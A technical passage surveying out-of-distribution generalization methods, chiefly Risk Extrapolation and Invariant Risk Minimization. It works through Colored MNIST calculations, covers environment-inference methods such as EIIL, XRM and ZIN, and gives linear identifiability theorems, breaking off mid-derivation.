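Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, point out that the worst case always lies at one of $m$ corners. Minimising it is therefore the same kind of problem as DRO, which gives no reason why extrapolating should be harder than interpolating. They find a difference in a repeated game, where an adversary chooses new weights each round and the learner updates its model. In this game, doing well against all the extrapolated combinations is NP-hard, and therefore far harder computationally than doing well against ordinary mixtures.

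### V-REx and the variance penalty

The second form, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\right).$$

At $\beta = 0$, V-REx is ERM, again with equal weight on each environment. As $\beta$ grows without limit, it also requires the risks to be exactly equal.

The gradient shows when training will raise a risk. If $\bar R$ is the mean of the training risks, the gradient of environment $e$ enters the update with a weight of

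$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\left(R^e - \bar R\right).$$

This weight is negative when $R^e$ lies more than $m/2\beta$ below the mean. Gradient descent then pushes that environment's risk up.

With two environments, the two forms of REx differ only in how they measure the gap between the risks. MM-REx is the average risk plus $(\tfrac12 - \lambda_{\min})$ times the absolute difference between the risks, while V-REx penalises the squared difference. The gradient of the absolute difference stays at full strength until the risks are equal and then abruptly changes sign, while the gradient of the squared difference shrinks as the gap closes. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suggest this is because its gradient is smoother.

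The variance also limits the worst training risk. *ProME* (2026), which applies the REx penalty to groups that an algorithm infers from the data, proves that with $K$ environments the worst risk is at most

$$\bar R + \sqrt{(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}}.$$

With two environments, the two sides are equal. The bound covers only the environments whose risks enter the variance, not new ones.

### Colored MNIST as a worked calculation

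In Colored MNIST, a digit's shape predicts its label equally well in every environment. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but its correlation with the label reverses at test time. The calculation below compares a rule that uses only colour with one that uses only shape, taking error rates as risks.

| Rule | Error, training 1 | Error, training 2 | Sum | Variance | Error, test |
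|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

ERM selects colour because 0.30 is less than 0.50. DRO also selects it because its worst error, 0.20, is less than 0.25.

The V-REx objective is $0.30 + 0.0025\beta$ for the colour rule and 0.50 for the shape rule, so V-REx selects shape once $\beta$ exceeds 80. Under the colour rule, the second environment's risk is 0.05 below the mean, so its weight in the gradient update is already negative once $\beta$ exceeds 20.

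The MM-REx objective is $0.2 - 0.1\lambda_{\min}$ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so MM-REx selects shape when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. At $\lambda_{\min} = -0.5$, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to an environment where colour is wrong 25% of the time, as often as shape.

The test environment lies much further along the same line. The three environments differ only in how often the colour contradicts the label, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of every combination of image, colour and label is a linear function of this number. Since $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, the test distribution is exactly 8 times the first training distribution minus 7 times the second. For any model and any loss,

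$$R^{\mathrm{test}} = 8R^1 - 7R^2 = R^1 + 7(R^1 - R^2).$$

The test error therefore rises by seven percentage points for each point by which the first training error exceeds the second. The colour rule has a gap of 10 points, so its error rises from 20% to 90%.

With $\lambda_{\min} = -7$, the test environment is one of the two corners that MM-REx considers. The other corner extrapolates in the opposite direction and gives colour an error probability of −0.6, which is impossible. This doesn't affect the colour rule's worst-case risk, which occurs at the first corner.

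These thresholds are specific to error rates. With cross-entropy, V-REx switches from the best colour-only model to the best shape-only model at a $\beta$ of about 90. A network can also combine the two features. In a logistic model that uses both, V-REx leaves a weight of roughly $190/\beta$ on colour for large $\beta$, compared with 1.1 on shape. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* distinguishes penalties that eliminate a feature at a finite strength from those that only shrink it, and by this calculation V-REx only shrinks the colour weight.

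The dataset suits REx unusually well because the test environment lies exactly on the line through the training environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) observes that V-REx's extrapolation depends on how diverse the training environments are. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that similar training risks prove nothing about a new environment unless it is related to the training environments.

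### Results on Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues took the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% ± 1.5 |
| DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% ± 0.4 |

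The main difference is between the three methods that look for invariance and the two that rely on colour. V-REx scores 1.8 points higher than IRM, but this lead is smaller than the reported spread of IRM's results, and Krueger and colleagues note that some scores in this comparison came from tuning on the test environment.

The timing of the penalty matters for REx as it does for IRM. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising the penalty's weight after about 100 passes through the training data. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned useful features, it drives the network towards a constant prediction. If the weight is raised only after the network has begun to memorise individual examples, the training losses are all small and differ little, so the penalty has little effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the weight when the gap between training and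 validation accuracy begins to grow. They saw this pattern only in their Colored MNIST runs and call for a test on another task.

### Unequal noise can favour the shortcut

Equal risk is a poor criterion when some environments are harder to predict than others. The two-variable example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, is such a case because the variance of $X_1$ and the noise variance of $Y$ are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other.

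The causal rule, which predicts $Y$ by $X_1$, has risks of 10 and 20. These errors are pure noise, so no better use of $X_1$ could reduce them. Predicting $Y$ by $X_2$ has a risk of 1 in both environments, because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The V-REx objectives are therefore

$$\text{causal rule: } 30 + 25\beta, \qquad \text{shortcut: } 2.$$

The shortcut has the lower value at every penalty weight $\beta$, and the gap grows with $\beta$. MM-REx also selects the shortcut whenever $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero or negative.

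No other linear rule rescues the method. For the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the difference between the two risks is

$$10\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right],$$

which is zero only when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, V-REx moves the weight on $X_2$ from ERM's 0.9375 up to 1. If $X_2$ then changes sign in an environment with noise variance 10, the V-REx predictor has a risk of 81, compared with 73.6 for ERM and 10 for the causal rule.

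This happens because REx penalises differences in loss between environments, whether they come from errors the model could avoid or from noise in the label. IRM's penalty depends only on whether the minimum of the loss has moved. In this example, the best multiple of $X_1$ is 1 in both environments, so extra noise raises the loss at that point without moving the minimum, and IRM does not penalise it.

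The difference comes from what each method requires to stay the same across environments. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) requires the whole distribution of errors to match, REx requires only their average size to match, and IRM requires only the average label for each feature value to match. When the amount of noise differs between environments, the causal rule therefore fails the ICP and REx tests but passes the IRM test.

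The effect on REx depends on which variance changes. In the table, the first environment has variances of 10 for $X_1$, 10 for the noise in $Y$ and 1 for the noise in $X_2$. The second environment doubles whichever variances are listed in the first column. The other columns give the weights each method puts on $X_1$ and $X_2$ as its penalty weight grows without limit, calculated from the formulas for risk and for the IRM penalty.

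| What changes | REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X_1$ | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.09, 0.91 |
| Noise in $X_2$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Noise in $Y$ | 0, 1 | −0.11, 1 |
| Variance of $X_1$ and noise in $Y$ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

When only the noise in $X_2$ changes, keeping the risks equal forces the weight on $X_2$ to zero, so REx finds the causal rule. When only the noise in $Y$ changes, keeping the risks equal requires using $X_2$ to cancel that noise completely, so REx selects the shortcut. Krueger and colleagues derive both results in general form.

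IRM also selects the shortcut over the causal rule in the third row, because the predictor $-0.11X_1 + X_2$ has zero IRM penalty in both environments and a risk of only 1.13. The causal rule still satisfies IRM's constraint when the noise is unequal, but the environments must also differ in ways that rule out lower-risk alternatives. Here the change in the variance of $X_1$ rules them out.

Krueger and colleagues confirmed REx's weakness on the eight linear test problems from the IRM paper. In the version with unscrambled inputs and no hidden variable, they measured the squared error of the learned weights on the effects of $Y$. This error was 0.008 for REx and 0.001 for IRM when the noise in $X_2$ varied, but 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM when the noise in $Y$ varied.

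They tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk. This did not solve the problem, and it made results worse where REx had worked, in one case raising the error on the causes of $Y$ from 0.001 to 0.816. The two-variable example suggests why. The variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so subtracting it leaves the causal rule with unequal risks of −10 and −20. A model that always predicts zero has an adjusted risk of 0 in both environments. With an unlimited penalty weight, REx would select that model or the equally poor rule $2X_1$.

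Subtracting only the noise variances, 10 and 20, would make REx select the causal rule. But that requires knowing in advance how much of each environment's risk is unavoidable.

### Covariate shift favours REx

REx's sensitivity to the difficulty of an environment can also help under pure covariate shift. IRM has no advantage over ERM in this case, because the link from input to label is already stable. REx still penalises the difference in risk that arises when the model performs worse on inputs that are more common in one environment.

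Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must label inputs "costly" or "cheap" but is too limited to tell them apart, so it can only choose how often to give each answer. Suppose that mislabelling a cheap input has a loss of 1 and mislabelling a costly input has a loss of 9. If costly inputs make up 2% of one training environment and 5% of the other, models trained with ERM or DRO always answer "cheap", with risks of 0.18 and 0.45. To equalise the risks, the model must answer "costly" 90% of the time, which gives a risk of 0.9 for any mix of inputs.

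That is the best possible guarantee, whereas ERM's risk would rise to 9 if every input were a high-loss one. But if the mix stays as it was in training, the risk is two to five times as high as ERM's.

To test the idea on images, Krueger and colleagues built three variants of Colored MNIST. Colour remains a shortcut in all of them, but the training environments also differ in one of three other ways:

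- **Class imbalance:** the share of digits from 0 to 4 varies.
- **Digit imbalance:** the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 varies, with 0 and 5 removed from the data.
- **Colour imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, and the share of each version varies.

A number $p$ between 0 and 0.5 controls the shift. Smaller values make the environments differ more, and at $p = 0$ they do not overlap. With the settings from the original IRM experiment, V-REx outperformed IRM on all three variants when results were averaged over three trials.

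Those settings might have been wrong for IRM on the new data. The researchers therefore drew 340 random combinations of settings for each value of $p$, varying the size of the network, the learning rate, the length of training and the strength and timing of the penalty. They counted how many combinations beat random guessing on the test environment, and found that none did for IRM when the shifts were strong.

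| Variant | $p$ | Success rate, REx | Success rate, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

This supports the claim that REx can handle both covariate shift and a changing shortcut when IRM fails. But the 2.0% success rate represents only about seven of 340 combinations, and the researchers identified them by their test accuracy, so someone without labelled test data would have had little chance of picking one. At higher values of $p$, where the shift is milder, REx succeeded less often than IRM because it more often learned degenerate rules such as "not colour".

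*Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) tested the methods on predicting how much energy a block of material stores when stretched, given a map of its stiffness based on a handwritten digit. In one covariate-shift test, the digit is up to 100 times as stiff as the background in one training environment and up to 90 times as stiff in the other. In the test environments, it is up to 75 or 50 times as stiff. The test shift therefore extends the difference between the training environments, as REx assumes.

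Yuan and colleagues compared ERM with IRM, REx and a method that aligns gradients between environments, using six benchmarks that cover covariate shift and two other kinds of shift. The specialised methods beat ERM in most cases, but Yuan and colleagues still see a need for methods that work across several kinds of shift.

### Control tasks with a misleading observation

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, involves both covariate shift, which favours REx, and uneven noise, which favours IRM. The shift occurs because the agent's behaviour changes which situations it encounters. The noise is uneven because randomness in the task and in the agent's actions affects some situations more than others.

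Krueger and colleagues modified simulated robotics tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They added noise to the normal observations, then appended one or two values copied from the true state before the noise. They multiplied these copies by 1 or 2 in training, depending on the environment, and by 3 at test. The copies are more accurate than the noisy observations, but an agent that relies on them will misread them at test because their scale has changed.

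The agent learned its representation partly by predicting its next three rewards from its next three actions. The researchers chose the penalty settings on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and used the same settings on two others, spinning an object with a finger and walking. REx outperformed both IRM and ERM over ten runs on each of these two tasks. Krueger and colleagues conclude that REx's advantage under covariate shift outweighed its problem with unequal noise. Two tasks are not enough to show that this holds for reinforcement learning in general.

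On financial data, the same researchers found almost no difference between the two penalties. They used 37 published indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise or fall the following year, treating each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Across 20 ways of dividing the years into training, validation and test data, average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for REx, and the differences were not statistically significant. IRM and REx often differed from ERM on individual divisions, but their predictions barely differed from each other.

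## Why must the family of possible distributions be specified in advance?

No training method can prepare a model for every possible distribution. For any rule that gives each input one of two labels, there is a conceivable environment in which every input has the other label, so the rule is wrong on every example. The worst case over all conceivable distributions is therefore equally bad for every rule, and we can't use it to choose between them.

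In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues use the term "perturbation set" for the family of distributions over which a method tries to keep the worst-case risk low. Choosing this set means making assumptions about what data the model may encounter later. IRM and REx restrict the set in different ways.

### Valid interventions in IRM

For IRM, the perturbation set is $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, the set of all environments. Arjovsky and colleagues define it by starting from one system of structural equations and listing the changes that count as valid. Write $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ for the direct causes of the label $Y$. An intervention is valid if it meets three conditions:

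1. The causal graph stays acyclic, so that no variable causes itself, even indirectly.
2. The average label for given values of its direct causes stays the same: $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$.
3. The variance of the label for given values of its direct causes stays within a finite range.

The second condition matters most. In the two-variable example, it rules out $Y \leftarrow -X_1 + \text{noise}$. If that change happened in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the causal rule would miss by $-2X_1$ plus noise, and its risk would rise from 10 to 50. The third condition limits the noise in the label, which could otherwise make every predictor's worst-case risk infinite. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this condition is unnecessary if a suitable baseline is subtracted from each environment's risk.

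They state that, within this set, a predictor is invariant exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and exactly when it predicts the average label from the direct causes alone. The result depends on how the set is defined, because an invariant predictor has no such guarantee if the link between the causes and the label can change.

The definition allows the amount of label noise to differ between environments in regression, but not in classification with labels of 0 and 1. The average of such a label is the probability $p$ of a 1, and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the variance cannot change unless the average does. In Colored MNIST, for example, reducing the share of flipped labels from 25% to 15% would raise the probability of label 1 for a picture of a 7 from 0.75 to 0.85, which would break the second condition.

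### Bounded extrapolation in REx

MM-REx defines its perturbation set as weighted combinations of the training distributions, with $\lambda_{\min}$ as the lowest permitted weight. This does not require a causal graph. Krueger and colleagues assume that the differences between training environments are representative of later shifts, which may be larger.

In Colored MNIST, a $\lambda_{\min}$ of −1 covers environments in which colour is wrong between 0% and 30% of the time. Covering the test environment requires a $\lambda_{\min}$ of −7 or lower, a value that cannot be determined from the two training environments.

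A lower $\lambda_{\min}$ allows larger shifts along the line through the two training environments but does not add new directions. If the test digits were drawn with a thicker pen and also had different colours, no value of $\lambda_{\min}$ would bring them into the set.

### What the user chooses before training

Anyone who uses these methods makes three separate choices, sometimes without noticing.

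| Choice | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|
| How to split the data | The user supplies the environments | The user supplies the environments |
| Which relation is stable | The average label for each feature value | The whole distribution of the label for each feature value |
| How far shifts may go | Any distance, if the intervention is valid | As far as $\lambda_{\min}$ allows |

The middle row follows *CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024), which introduces a measure of how invariant a learned representation is. Tang and Liu say that methods of this kind require at least a stable average and that REx makes a stronger assumption, although the REx penalty compares only average losses.

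In the standard Colored MNIST environments, the split exposes colour as a shortcut, but DRO still relies on it because the permitted shifts are too small. The opposite mistake, applying a strong penalty to an unhelpful split, can be worse.

### A reversed Colored MNIST

Which feature has a stable link to the label depends on how the data are split into environments. Suppose colour gives the wrong label 20% of the time in both training environments, while shape is wrong 25% of the time in one and 15% in the other. The two features are equally accurate on average, but only colour has a stable link to the label.

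Code the label $Y$, the colour $C$ and the shape $S$ as $+1$ or $-1$, use squared loss, and let the model predict $aC + bS$. Assume that the errors of colour and shape are independent. The mean of $CY$ is then 0.6 in both environments, and the mean of $SY$, written $s$, is 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other. The IRM penalty is zero in an environment when

$$a^2 + b^2 + 1.2\,s\,ab = 0.6\,a + s\,b.$$

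Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $b(1.2a - 1) = 0$, so either $b = 0$ or $a = 0.83$. But $a = 0.83$ would require $b^2$ to be negative, so $b$ must be 0. The remaining solutions are $a = 0$, which is useless, and $a = 0.6$, so IRM keeps colour and discards shape.

REx selects the same model. The risks in the two environments differ by $0.2\,b\,(1.2a - 2)$, which is zero if $b = 0$ or $a = 1.67$. The best model with $b = 0$ is again $0.6C$, with a risk of 0.64, while no model with $a = 1.67$ has a risk below 1.78.

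The table compares this model with ERM. In the last two columns, the named feature is wrong 90% of the time. The other feature has an error rate seen in training (25% for shape, 20% for colour).

| Method | Weights on colour, shape | Risk, training 1 | Risk, training 2 | Risk, colour reversed | Risk, shape reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| IRM or REx, unlimited penalty | 0.6, 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.32 | 0.64 |

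The penalty works as intended if shape reverses, but if colour reverses, it makes the model worse than ERM and worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has a risk of 1. Most people would call colour the shortcut because they know that shape defines a digit. Neither penalty contains that knowledge, so both treat whatever varies between the supplied environments as the shortcut.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on images. In their reversed dataset, colour indicates the wrong label 15% of the time in both environments, while shape does so 20% of the time in one and 30% in the other. They chose these numbers so that the pooled data have the same distribution as in the standard Colored MNIST. Given the true environments, IRM learned to rely on shape in the standard version, with a test accuracy of 66.4%, and on colour in the reversed one, with a test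 accuracy of 84.7%.

The same pile of images could therefore support either conclusion, depending on how someone divides it.

### Do these methods need to know the test distribution?

Proponents of IRM and REx often argue that these methods need no knowledge of the test distribution. Krueger and colleagues present data from several environments as an alternative to choosing the perturbation set by assumption. They are right in the sense that neither method trains on test data, labelled or unlabelled, whereas domain adaptation typically uses unlabelled examples from the new setting.

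Choosing the environments already involves a prediction about the test distribution. Someone who groups photographs by country is assuming that future photographs will differ in the way that photographs from different countries do. If the change is instead a new type of camera, and the countries all used the same cameras, the grouping gives no protection against that change.

IRM needs data split into environments where the shortcut's link to the label varies, but the user doesn't have to identify the shortcut or label it in each example. On Colored MNIST, for example, IRM receives images, labels and environment numbers, but no variable for colour. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting a dataset in half at random doesn't work, because both halves have the same distribution. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show in a linear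 model that if the average shortcut features for given robust features are the same in every environment, the robust part can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking constructed environments by measuring how well the input predicts the environment. The paper requires at least one input feature to share 0.05 nats of information with the environment label, and argues that below this level its own variance penalty has nothing to penalise. REx does not need this much information. In the standard Colored MNIST, colour and shape each have the same distribution in both environments, and together they carry only about 0.0014 nats of information about which environment an image came from. REx still works there because it compares losses, which depend on the labels as well as the inputs.

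The environments must differ, but the split that creates them must also preserve the stable relation. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy it. Suppose someone who suspects that colour is a shortcut puts all the red digits in one environment and all the green ones in the other. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, an image whose shape indicates label 1 has that label 94% of the time if it is red, but only 35% of the time if it is green. The link between shape and label now differs between the environments, so IRM would treat shape as a shortcut too. This happens because colour depends on the label, so selecting by colour also selects by label.

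### Inferring the environments

Many datasets come with no record of their environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover useful ones from the inputs and labels alone. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Freeze it, give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
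3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or another method that uses environments.

If the reference model relies only on colour, the split that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, compared with 80% and 90% in the original environments. Shape still predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both.

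On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. EIIL's lead over IRM is about as large as the reported spread of either result, but matching IRM without the environment labels is still notable.

Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the best split requires prior knowledge of the shortcut, or a reference model that extracts it. They tested this by varying the label noise. Colour is wrong 15% of the time on average, so ERM relies on colour when the label noise is high and on shape when it is low. EIIL matched or beat IRM when the noise was above 20%, but failed below 10%, where the reference model used shape and EIIL built environments that made shape look unstable. With a hand-coded colour model as the reference, EIIL did well at every noise level.

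The reversed dataset of Lin and colleagues exposes the same weakness. The figures are test accuracies.

| Method | Receives the true environments? | Colored MNIST | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL fails on the reversed version because it cannot distinguish the pooled data from those in the original version. Its reference model again relies on colour, so EIIL again learns to discard colour, even though colour is now the robust feature.

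Lin and colleagues prove that, for any pooled distribution of the kind they study, they can construct a second process that generates the same distribution but has different robust features. An algorithm that receives only inputs and labels cannot distinguish the two processes, so it needs either extra information or an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

EIIL assumes that ERM prefers the shortcut. Researchers often add that networks learn shortcuts early, so it is important to stop training the reference model at the right time. Creager and colleagues found that partly trained reference models worked better on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Choosing the stopping point usually requires a validation set whose groups people have already labelled.

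Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) remove the need for those labels in *Discovering Environments with XRM*. They train two networks on different random halves of the data. When one network confidently mislabels an example from the other's half, the other tends to adopt the mistaken label. This drives both networks towards the easy pattern. Examples that either network gets wrong at the end of training form one environment, and the rest form the other.

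Pezeshki and colleagues then used DRO with one group for each combination of label and inferred environment. Across seven datasets, accuracy on the worst group averaged 78.1%, compared with 70.1% when people had supplied the environments. The difference comes entirely from a version of Colored MNIST on which the human grouping gave only 10.1%. Without that dataset, the average is 79.5% with inferred environments and 80.1% with human-supplied ones.

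That is a strong result for a method with no environment labels, but XRM still depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the robust feature. By Lin and colleagues' argument, XRM cannot find the right environments for both versions of Colored MNIST, because the two versions have the same pooled data.

### Adding information about each example

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise called ZIN. The user supplies auxiliary information $Z$ about each example, such as the time or place of collection, but does not have to divide the examples into environments. ZIN learns a function of $Z$ that divides them so that the invariance penalty is as large as possible, while training the model to keep that penalty small.

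For this to work, $Z$ has to satisfy two conditions. First, once the robust features are known, no division based on $Z$ can add information about the label; otherwise, ZIN may discard robust features. Second, for every shortcut feature, some division based on $Z$ must change that feature's link to the label, or ZIN may keep a shortcut. Lin and colleagues prove that, under further technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

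The first condition is why ZIN cannot use the label to divide examples into environments, or assign each example freely as EIIL does. Either method could put every example with label 1 in one environment and every example with label 0 in the other, and then no useful feature would have a stable link to the label.

In one simulation, the robust feature was right 90% of the time, while a shortcut agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. Given only the time of each example, ZIN had a worst-case test accuracy of 85.4%. IRM with the true split reached 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

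The effect of the choice of $Z$ is clearer in real data. In a test on celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiles and the shortcut was gender. With one annotated attribute as $Z$, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. With seven attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses, it was 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0%, but its environments came from the gender labels.

In another test, the model had to identify types of land cover in Africa after training on satellite data from elsewhere. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate variables, while ERM scored 58.3%. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict the land cover itself, which violates the first condition. They advise against using a direct cause or effect of the label as $Z$. Following this advice takes some knowledge of how the data arose, so ZIN's users must still judge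 which background variables are safe to use, though this is easier than defining the environments themselves.

Later work has kept this requirement. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) attribute the failures of an earlier IRM variant to a lack of diversity in the training environments and an inflexible penalty. Their method learns the penalty's weight during training: one set of parameters is trained to increase the penalty while the model is trained to reduce the total loss. They report improvements in most of their experiments. But when the environments are unknown, their method still infers them from auxiliary information, as ZIN does, and a better penalty cannot add a kind of variation that the data and the auxiliary information lack.

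### Environments for language models

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, starts from the premise that a model trained to predict text will repeat a false statement if it is common enough in the training data. If one large source repeated that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would become more likely to give that answer. A person would check whether newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers agreed. Lopez-Paz treats such information channels as environments and agreement across them as evidence of truth.

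Lopez-Paz also sketches a procedure for a single language model, in which the environments are the contexts of a question. The model suggests perspectives that might change the answer, answers from each of them, and then extracts what the answers have in common. For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer. The procedure uses prompts instead of IRM's training penalty. Lopez-Paz reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the procedure works.

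Choosing environments is as difficult here as it is for images. Lopez-Paz accepts that no general recipe exists and draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that scientists revise their list of relevant changes as they learn more facts. On this view, researchers have to specify the perturbation set before each round of training or questioning, but they can revise it afterwards. Letting the model propose its own contexts automates part of the revision, but contexts from one model are not independent sources. If an error runs through the whole training corpus, every simulated specialist may repeat it, and exposing it would take other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

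Lopez-Paz also considers models that keep learning from their users, and suggests treating unrelated groups of users as environments. He advises against using time periods as environments, because a model that kept only what was stable over time would discard new facts. Time was a good basis for the split in the ZIN simulation, where only the shortcut changed over time, but a model that has to keep up with events needs to learn some of what changes.

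## How many environments are needed, and how different must they be?

In the two-variable example, two environments are enough for IRM to find the causal rule, but that example has only one shortcut feature. Real data may have hundreds of shortcuts that can each vary differently. Several theorems give the number of environments needed for linear models, but the main result for nonlinear models, such as neural networks, is negative.

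### IRM's linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the data in each environment come from

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

$Z_1$ contains the robust features, $\gamma$ their fixed weights, and $\epsilon$ zero-mean noise independent of $Z_1$. $Z_2$ contains the shortcuts, which may be correlated in any way with $Z_1$ and the noise. A fixed matrix $S$ mixes the two kinds of feature into the $d$ inputs in $X$, and the model receives only $X$. Some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from $X$. The data need not be Gaussian or come from a causal graph.

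The representation $\Phi$ is a matrix of rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other $d - r$. The theorem applies to training environments in "linear general position of degree $r$". If $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor in all of them, that predictor is also invariant in every environment in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$.

Linear general position has two parts. The number of environments, $m$, must satisfy

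$$m > d - r + \frac{d}{r},$$

and the environments must differ in enough directions. To state the second part, let $v^*$ be the robust rule, which predicts $\gamma^\top Z_1$, and let $v$ be any other linear rule. Define

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e \epsilon^e\right].$$

This is half the gradient of the squared-error risk at $v$ in environment $e$. For every $v$ other than $v^*$, the vectors $q_e$ must span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

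The proof starts with an invariant predictor, whose classifier is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every training environment. No change to the weights of the kept features can lower the risk in any of these environments, so each vector $q_e$ must lie in the space that $\Phi$ discards, which has $d - r$ dimensions. Together, these vectors cannot span more than $d - r$ dimensions, so the predictor must be $v^*$.

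The formula for $m$ comes from counting equations. The vectors $q_e$ form the rows of an $m \times d$ matrix. These rows span only $d - r$ dimensions if the matrix entries satisfy $r(m - d + r)$ independent equations, and choosing $v$ gives only $d$ adjustable numbers. When there are more equations than adjustable numbers, a solution almost never exists for randomly chosen environments.

The table shows the count for 20 inputs.

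| Rank $r$ of the representation | $d - r + d/r$ | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 5 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

Representations that keep more of the input need fewer environments, but the number soon becomes impractical. For an image of 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires 853 environments, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic.

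### Why more environments may not help

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that linear general position almost always holds once there are enough environments. The sets of input covariance matrices that violate it have measure zero, so a randomly chosen set would violate it with probability zero. Real environments are not chosen at random, though, and may differ in only one or two respects.

In the two-variable example, $d = 2$ and the representation that keeps only $X_1$ has rank 1, so the vectors $q_e$ must span both dimensions for every wrong rule. For the rule that always predicts zero, $q_e = -\sigma^2(1, 2)$. Changing $\sigma^2$ changes the length of this vector but not its direction, so no number of different $\sigma^2$ values would put the environments in linear general position. An environment that changed the variance of $X_1$ without changing the noise in $Y$ would add the missing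 direction.

The failure is harmless here because $2X_1 - X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ in every training environment, so a model that uses it predicts zero, which IRM's risk term rules out. In larger problems, an undetected direction could contain a useful shortcut.

### Three interventions per variable for REx

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains a similar theorem for REx. It concerns linear structural equation models in which the inputs include all direct causes of $Y$, and the noise in $Y$ stays the same across environments. The environments must include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different constant. If a linear predictor has exactly the same squared-error risk in every environment, its weights are the causal ones.

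The number three comes from a quadratic equation. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the true causal weight of $X_j$ and the predictor's weight, so that the prediction error is $\sum_j \delta_j X_j$ plus the noise in $Y$. Suppose that some of these differences are not zero. Among the inputs with a non-zero difference, choose one, $X_k$, that does not influence any of the others. If an intervention sets $X_k$ to $x$, the error becomes $\delta_k x + U$, where $U$ has the same distribution for every $x$. The risk is then

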